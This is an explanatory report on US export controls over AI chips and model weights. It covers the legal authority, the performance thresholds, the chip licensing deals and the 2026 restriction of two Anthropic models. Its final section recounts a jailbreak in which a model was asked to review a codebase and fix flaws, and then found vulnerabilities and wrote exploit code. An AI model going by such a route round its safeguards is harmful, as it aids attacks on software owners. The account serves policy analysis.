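# US Export Controls on AI Chips and Model Weights: Congress or the Executive, and the Effects on American and Chinese AI

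## What is controlled and who has the power to control it

The United States restricts exports of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and it has at times restricted AI models as well. The present controls date from 2022, when the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell certain advanced chips to China, according to *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (ABC News, 2026). The executive branch has since tightened, loosened and bargained over those controls, and in June 2026 it briefly cut off foreign access to two models made by the American company Anthropic. Members of Congress are now trying to write chip controls into statute. People disagree about which branch should set the controls, whether lost sales slow American product development, and whether a shortage of chips slows Chinese AI.

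### Chips and model weights

An AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights. To train a model, a developer runs text or other data through it, compares its output with the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats this a huge number of times. To run the finished model, a computer passes a user's input through the weights without changing them. Both jobs consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. An AI chip can perform many more of these operations at once than an ordinary processor can. The H100, which the California company Nvidia announced in 2022, has 528 "tensor cores", circuits that specialise in this arithmetic, according to Nvidia (2022).

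Large AI models need many chips. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing one copy of the model takes five chips, and a company with millions of users runs many copies. Training takes far more chips. In its H100 data sheet, Nvidia projected that about 8,000 of them would train a model of 395 billion weights on a trillion fragments of text in 20 hours. One chip would take about 18 years, even if the model could fit on it. The chips are also scarce because, as ABC News explained, only a few companies can make them and the specialised memory they need is in short supply.

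Unlike a chip, which an inspector can count, a set of weights is a file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell remote access, which lets customers send questions to the model over a network without receiving the chips or the weights. Export law developed around shipments, so it fits chips best, weights less well and remote access worst.

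### From the Constitution to the licence

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations but forbids taxes on exports. Congress has delegated much of its commerce power to the executive, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (2026). For goods with both civilian and military uses, it did so through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), passed as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Earlier export control laws expired at set dates, and when Congress let them lapse, presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers. ECRA has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2021), so the executive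 does not need Congress to renew it.

ECRA grants broad power, naming no chip and setting no threshold. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, keeps a list of controlled items and a second list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. The Secretary requires licences, attaches conditions to them, suspends or revokes them, and may take any other necessary action that the law does not otherwise prohibit. In the same text, Congress also requires the executive to evaluate the effect of controls on US technological leadership and competitiveness "on an ongoing basis" and to apply what it finds so as to avoid harming that leadership.

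The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls day to day and writes the Export Administration Regulations, which contain the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, a technical description and a reason for control. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. An item not on the list may still need a licence if the buyer or intended use is restricted.

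An export licence is permission for a particular sale or transfer. The exporter applies to BIS, which has nine days to decide the application, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application, and a department that gives no recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection. If departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee, whom the Secretary of Commerce selects, decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President. The Congressional Research Service's 2021 description of this procedure gives a 90-day limit for everything below the President and no limit for the President.

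These steps come from a 1995 executive order. In ECRA, Congress said only that the administration of controls "should be consistent" with that order, and it did so in a nonbinding "sense of Congress" clause in the U.S. Code. ECRA does require "appropriate" agencies to participate, but a president could change the appeals process by issuing another order.

BIS regulations also set whether reviewers presume approval, presume denial, or decide case by case. Some lawyers regard a presumption of denial as a ban in practice. BIS can therefore open or close a market without changing the licence requirement. In January 2026, for example, it moved one class of chips bound for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

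The word "export" covers more than shipment. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer who is a foreign national, this legally counts as a "deemed export" to the engineer's country of citizenship or permanent residence. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reviewed 1,320 applications for deemed-export licences in 2019, about 4% of all the applications it received. Of those 1,320, about 44% concerned Chinese nationals. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a control on model technology can affect their staff as well as their customers.

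US export controls also apply to some products made abroad. Nvidia designs the H100 in California, for example, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. The rules cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule extends them to certain goods with no American parts, if the maker used specified US technology or software, or a plant that depends on equipment derived from them. Nearly every advanced chip plant depends on such equipment. A factory in Taiwan may therefore need a US licence to fill a Chinese company's order for an AI chip, even if the Chinese company designed the chip itself.

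### How the law measures a chip

A control on "advanced" chips needs a definition of advanced. BIS rewrote entry 3A090 in October 2023, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the entry now relies on two numbers. Total processing performance measures speed:

**Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the figure on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip can typically handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so without bit length, the maker's choice of number format would distort the comparison.

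Performance density divides the result by the size of the chip:

**Performance density = total processing performance ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres**

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies with modern three-dimensional transistors, so it excludes the memory stacked beside the processor.

Nvidia's H100 data sheet gives most speeds "with sparsity", a technique that doubles throughput by skipping some of the zeros in a model. The legal formula uses the speed without sparsity, which is half as high according to the data sheet. Nvidia's current product page lists the same speeds as the data sheet. The calculation below is for the SXM version of the chip, the one for large servers.

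| Number format | Data sheet speed (trillion operations per second) | Speed without sparsity | Bit length | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| 16-bit | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 64-bit (tensor cores) | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |

When the formats give different results, the highest counts, so the H100 scores 15,832. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, and its performance density is therefore 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. Nvidia also sells a slower version on a plug-in card, which scores 12,104 and has a density of about 14.9 on the same die.

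The second number, density, is meant to stop companies from evading the limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would score 3,958, which is below 4,800, the highest threshold in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), a bill on chip exports. A buyer could wire the four together and recover most of the original chip's performance. But each quarter would still have a density of 19.4, so a rule that also tests density would cover it.

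Neither number accounts for memory, even though the speed at which a chip fetches weights from memory often limits how fast it runs a finished model. A chip with a modest score and fast memory can run models better than its score suggests.

### Four forms of control

The same chip restriction can take four legal forms, which differ a good deal in who has a say and how long they last.

A statute is the hardest form of control to make or undo. Both houses of Congress must pass it, and the President must sign it unless two-thirds of each house override a veto. Congress usually hears from the agencies and from industry, though no law requires it to consult them. The text is public from the day a member introduces it. BIS cannot write a rule that contradicts a statute, and only a later statute can repeal it, although a court can strike it down as unconstitutional. The AI OVERWATCH Act would add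 a section on chips to ECRA and take its two performance measures from entry 3A090 as it stood on 15 December 2025, so BIS could not loosen the law by editing its own list.

Most chip controls so far have been published rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes them, and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult State, Defense and Energy. The President must also give one committee in each house advance notice of any amendment, with an explanation, but the committees have no vote. A rule can take effect as soon as it appears in the Federal Register. One chip rule (Federal Register, 2025) took effect on the day it was published, 16 January 2025, and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply with its new requirements. A later rule can undo an earlier one. Also in January 2025, BIS issued a rule on the worldwide spread of advanced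 AI models and large chip clusters. In May, under a new administration, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind that rule.

An is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for stated exports, is quicker still. For supercomputers and advanced chips, the procedure is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *“Supercomputer,” “Advanced-Node Integrated Circuits,” and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment End Use Controls* (2025). The notice must come from, or at the direction of, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration. It can be oral if a written version follows within two working days. The regulation does not require any other department to agree to an individual letter. Outsiders learn of a letter only if the company or the government discloses it, and BIS can also withdraw it privately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations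 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such letters as often preceding public rules and identifies ECRA as the most likely authority for the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

This power is used regularly, but its limits are not fully clear. Just Security ties it to activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and one subsection of ECRA has roughly that limit. But another subsection provides for individual notices that a licence "is required to export" and does not mention weapons. Read on its own, it would support a letter about almost any controlled item.

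The last form is a negotiated condition on a licence. ECRA lets the Secretary attach conditions, and the executive can use that power to bargain with a company that wants to sell. Other departments review the licence as usual, but ECRA sets out no procedure for the bargain. ECRA keeps licence applications confidential by default, so the public learns only the terms that the parties announce. The executive can end the arrangement by suspending or revoking the licence.

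Congress did put one limit on such deals in ECRA, which bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with" a licence application. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% payment, which the administration then arranged to collect as an import tariff. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service found it debatable whether such a tariff avoids the fee ban, and uncertain whether it avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes. It found no court decision interpreting the fee ban.

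Courts have fewer grounds to overturn export controls than most other regulations. Ordinarily, the Administrative Procedure Act requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer them, and it lets anyone the rule injures ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary. ECRA, as codified in the U.S. Code, exempts export controls from nearly all of these provisions, apart from certain penalty proceedings. BIS often invites comments anyway, but it can enforce the rule while it reads them. An exporter can still argue that the executive has violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under ECRA, but those claims are narrower than the usual complaint that an agency reasoned badly.

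Even if there is a good legal case against the 25% payment, someone with the right to sue must want to bring it. A chip company that won in court might lose its licence. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026 over the arrangement, but they asked for access to its records and did not ask the court to cancel the deal. The Congressional Research Service concluded that if no suitable plaintiff appears, Congress's response may settle in practice whether the executive has the power to make such deals.

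## How the executive has controlled chip sales since 2022

### From private letters to published thresholds

The first US controls aimed at AI chips for China came in private letters. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it immediately needed a licence to export its A100 chip, or the forthcoming H100, to China or Russia. The requirement also covered any later Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's American competitor AMD received a similar letter affecting its MI250 chip. In a filing five days later, Nvidia told investors that officials wanted to keep the chips from military users in the two countries.

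On 7 October 2022 BIS followed the letters with a published rule that created entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List. Under the rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800 for speed multiplied by bit length, an early version of total processing performance. The second was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second in and out of the chip. The A100 met both, with a score of 4,992 and a rate of exactly 600. BIS said that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its own population.

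Nvidia responded with chips that reached one threshold but stayed below the other. The A800 kept all of the A100's processing speed but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was a similar variant of the H100. The slower connection matters more when thousands of chips train a model together than when a chip works alone, because chips training together must constantly share results.

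BIS closed this route on 17 October 2023. It replaced the transfer-rate test with measures of total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. A data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The A800 and H800 both had a TPP above 4,800, so they needed a licence. A lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could sell these chips to China only after notifying BIS, which could then require a licence. The rule also covered buyers outside China if they or their parent companies had their headquarters in China.

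BIS explained that chips just under the 2022 limits could still train large AI models. Its new rule gave exporters 30 days to prepare, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to apply it immediately to its fastest data-centre chips. That December, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a threshold, she would "control it the very next day."

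Nvidia designed another chip around the thresholds, the H20, and the government did not restrict it for more than a year. Its processing score of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is just under the 3.2 threshold. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing score, but it reads data from memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350, so it runs trained models better than one would expect from its processing score.

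On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it weights. The rule required a licence to send China any stack with a bandwidth above two gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which every stack then in production exceeded. The foreign direct product rule extended this requirement to SK Hynix and Samsung, the South Korean companies that make most of this memory. BIS wanted to make it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, so it left out memory already mounted beside a finished processor. This allowed Nvidia to keep selling the H20 to China.

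### The quotas of the AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Earlier chip rules had concerned China and a few dozen other countries, but the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with different treatment for different countries.

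Buyers in 18 close allies faced no quota. Exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries each received a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 units per chip. Orders of up to 26.9 million units per company per year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count against the quota. Large data-centre operators could apply for a status that let them exceed the quota if they took security measures. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the controls necessary for national security and said that new exceptions would ease exports to places that raised no such concern. The rule also controlled the weights of some closed models.

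A companion rule of 16 January 2025 required chip plants such as TSMC's to presume that any advanced processor they were asked to make was a restricted AI chip, unless BIS had approved the chip's designer or someone reliable could show otherwise. BIS aimed the rule at Chinese designers who ordered AI chips through other companies.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule's quotas, the Trump administration announced through BIS that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the countries placed in its second tier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that industry and allied governments had also protested. The administration made the change by announcement and left the rule's text in the regulations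 for another 18 months.

That shortcut caused a dispute over which restrictions remained in force. The Biden administration had folded its earlier restrictions on Chinese companies abroad into the Diffusion Rule. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, suggests that the decision not to enforce the rule therefore opened a gap. Companies in China still could not buy Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation, but their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could buy servers full of them.

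BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance that sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere outside the United States needed a licence. A spokesperson said the requirement had been "in place since 2023", as Tolomia (2026) reported in Quartz. If BIS is right, anyone who sold such chips to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence in the intervening year broke the law, but if Feith is right, they used a loophole that the government had created by accident.

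### The H20 and the 15% payment

On 9 April 2025 the government sent Nvidia another letter, which required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS did not change its published thresholds, so the H20 now needed a licence even though it still complied with them. AMD also needed a licence for its MI308, which it had designed for China.

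The government reversed its decision within about three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Feith pointed out that in the same month the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries.

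In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to share 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China with the government in return for the licences, according to Associated Press' *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026). President Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

The revenue share was a negotiated condition with loosely defined terms. In its quarterly filing at the end of August, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. No public document specified when the companies would pay or how officials would calculate the amount.

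There was also little revenue to share. Nvidia had sold no H20s under the new licences by the time of that filing, partly because Beijing discouraged purchases. It reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October. Even if all those chips went to China, the government's 15% share would be $7.5 million, and it is unclear whether the government collected that much.

### The H200 and the 25% payment

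On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to "approved customers" in China, with 25% going to the United States. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100 and faster memory. Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and that it excluded Blackwell chips. BIS had reviewed license applications for high-end AI chips with a presumption of denial since 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

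BIS carried out the decision with a published rule, which took effect on 15 January 2026 and moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS had not previously combined the processing score with a memory limit for finished chips. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company cannot design a new one for China alone, as Nvidia had done with the H20.

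The new limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which BIS named in the rule as an example alongside the H200. The scores below are based on the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Main US action on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | Licence required by letter, August 2022 |
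| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 2,039 | Licence required by rule, October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Licence required by letter, April 2025; licences granted from August 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review, January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review, January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

An applicant must also certify that its exports will not delay any order from an American customer or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve one, and that its total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant must list any remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An independent American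 laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States. BIS said it made the change to support American leadership in AI, and that the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

The testing condition also explains how the 25% payment works. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the lenient review covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries. The chips must therefore enter the United States for testing. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that they would then presumably owe a 25% import tariff, which took effect on the same day as the BIS rule.

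The 2025 arrangement relied on the companies to hand over part of their revenue, with no published rule requiring it. The 2026 version is a customs duty, due when the chips enter the United States and before the Chinese buyer receives them. Nvidia sent its H200s through the United States so that the duty could be collected, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

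Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of its 2026 reporting, the only quarter with substantial sales. A 25% duty on that amount would be $600 million, although customs officials may value a chip below its sale price. It is unclear how much the government has received.

### What BIS approved and what reached China

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records that are normally confidential under ECRA, using an exception for cases where secrecy would harm the national interest. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 of them, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals, granted from December 2025 to May 2026, covered chips including the H200 and the MI325X.

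The largest buyers included well-known Chinese technology companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this "calls into question" whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

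The criticism is weaker for the buyers that the Pentagon listed only after BIS had approved their licences. But Tencent, which had the largest of these four allocations, had been on the list since January 2025.

The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, also objected to two companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he called suspected smuggling fronts. Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three unnamed people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

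Nvidia replied that the review took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. BIS said several agencies had taken part. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, noted that BIS had approved only about one in four of the chips requested, which did not suggest it was approving requests without scrutiny. But a company can ask for more chips than it expects to get, so this ratio is weak evidence of how carefully BIS vetted each buyer.

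Few of the approved chips reached China at first. The records described the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of 11 May 2026. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Larger deliveries began that summer, after Beijing started to let some of the chips in. By August ByteDance and Tencent had approval to receive their first H200s under Chinese import licences, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and the $2.4 billion came in the third.

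On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and that its sales forecast included none, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia made this decision itself. The January rule still allows BIS to license the H200, the MI325X and weaker chips that meet its conditions. Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, remain off limits to China.

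### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The controls described so far apply when a chip changes hands. A Chinese company could avoid them by renting computing power from a data centre in another country, because the chips never went to China and their owner was not Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials said they wanted to align the treatment of remote access with existing limits on physical shipments.

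An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That is equivalent to about 758 H100s. BIS counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites. As Morrison Foerster explained, the rule also applies if someone starts using the chips to serve Chinese customers after delivery, even if they had no part in the original sale.

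Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its quotas, and restores the older licence requirements for several groups of countries. It may not settle the dispute over whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal. Morrison Foerster called some of what BIS wrote in the rule on that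 question "contestable".

BIS also said in the press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. ECRA names neither among the bodies that the Secretary of Commerce must consult. Stan reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

### The gap in the export blacklist

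BIS can also restrict particular buyers, whatever chip they want. Its main tool is the Entity List, a public blacklist of foreign companies and other organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and usually cannot get one. BIS added 140 names on the day of its December 2024 memory rule. S&P Global (2026) reported that the agency last added names in October 2025 and had added no more by 17 July 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, counted this as the longest pause since 2008.

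BIS has to keep adding companies to its blacklist because a listed company can buy through a new or unlisted one. In 2025 it tried to reduce that problem with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by a listed one. Feith told the Senate that the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. The gap in additions began the month Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. The administration may have shelved the rule and paused additions to protect the trade truce, although the timing alone does not prove it.

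In July 2026, Kessler was asking Congress to raise BIS's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. When a Republican member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked whether Congress should look at BIS policy first, Kessler defended the agency's record by saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

BIS was still restricting some Chinese companies, and had reportedly used is-informed letters to limit sales to one Chinese chip plant. Feith told the senators that such letters could not replace a broader, sustained public effort to list companies.

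## How controls were extended to model weights and model access

### The unenforced rule on weights

The first US export control on model weights came in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also set national quotas for chips. BIS added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a model was covered if training it took at least 10²⁶ computational operations. That is about 300 times the computation used to train GPT-3. Eight thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need about a year to perform that many operations.

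A developer needed a licence to send such weights to a broad set of countries. BIS exempted companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries, unless the weights were going somewhere under a US arms embargo. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology. In the *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS told companies that rent out computing power to treat it as a red flag if a customer based in certain countries wanted help training a model above the threshold. Such a customer could otherwise train a model on rented chips and take the finished weights home.

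BIS did not control weights that anyone could already download, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explained. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

No developer had to apply for a licence under entry 4E091, because BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before the compliance deadline. Even if BIS had enforced the entry, it would have covered only copies of the weights, so a customer in Brazil could have put questions to a controlled model without needing a licence.

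### The June 2026 letters

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable new models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities.

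The order says that nothing in its section on model releases authorises requiring a licence to release a new model. But another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its authority over exports.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and its filters blocked many requests related to cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work, such as finding flaws in software before attackers do.

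On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, told Anthropic in a letter that it now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered deemed exports, so it also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Only US citizens, lawful permanent residents and organisations incorporated in the country were exempt.

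Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston also counted as a foreign person. The order took effect immediately, so the company disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans whom Lutnick had not restricted. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while evaluating them. The US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market.

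Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on 26 June. His second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations regained access. Fable 5 remained fully restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

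On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion here means the models reaching people who should not have them. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 went back online on 1 July.

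In its own published list of commitments, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint testing. As with the H20 and H200 chips, the executive had lifted a restriction after negotiating terms with one company.

### The dispute over the danger

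Lutnick's first letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and that the result was to make a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, Anthropic refused, and the export control was a last resort.

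The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic later confirmed that Fable 5 had found several vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

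Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration of the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model.

Those tests are good evidence that the flaws in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about what else attackers might have obtained from Fable 5 with the technique, because Anthropic describes its underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded to the report by training a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often.

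Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the June letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. Members asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he replied, according to S&P Global, and he said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

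According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the original and repaired versions of Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. Anthropic did not date the tests, however, so the centre may have reached that view only after Lutnick sent the letter.

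Kessler also testified that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. The Commerce Department could therefore shut off the models on its own. But if Anthropic had applied to restore a foreign customer's access, the application would normally have gone to the State, Defense and Energy Departments as well.

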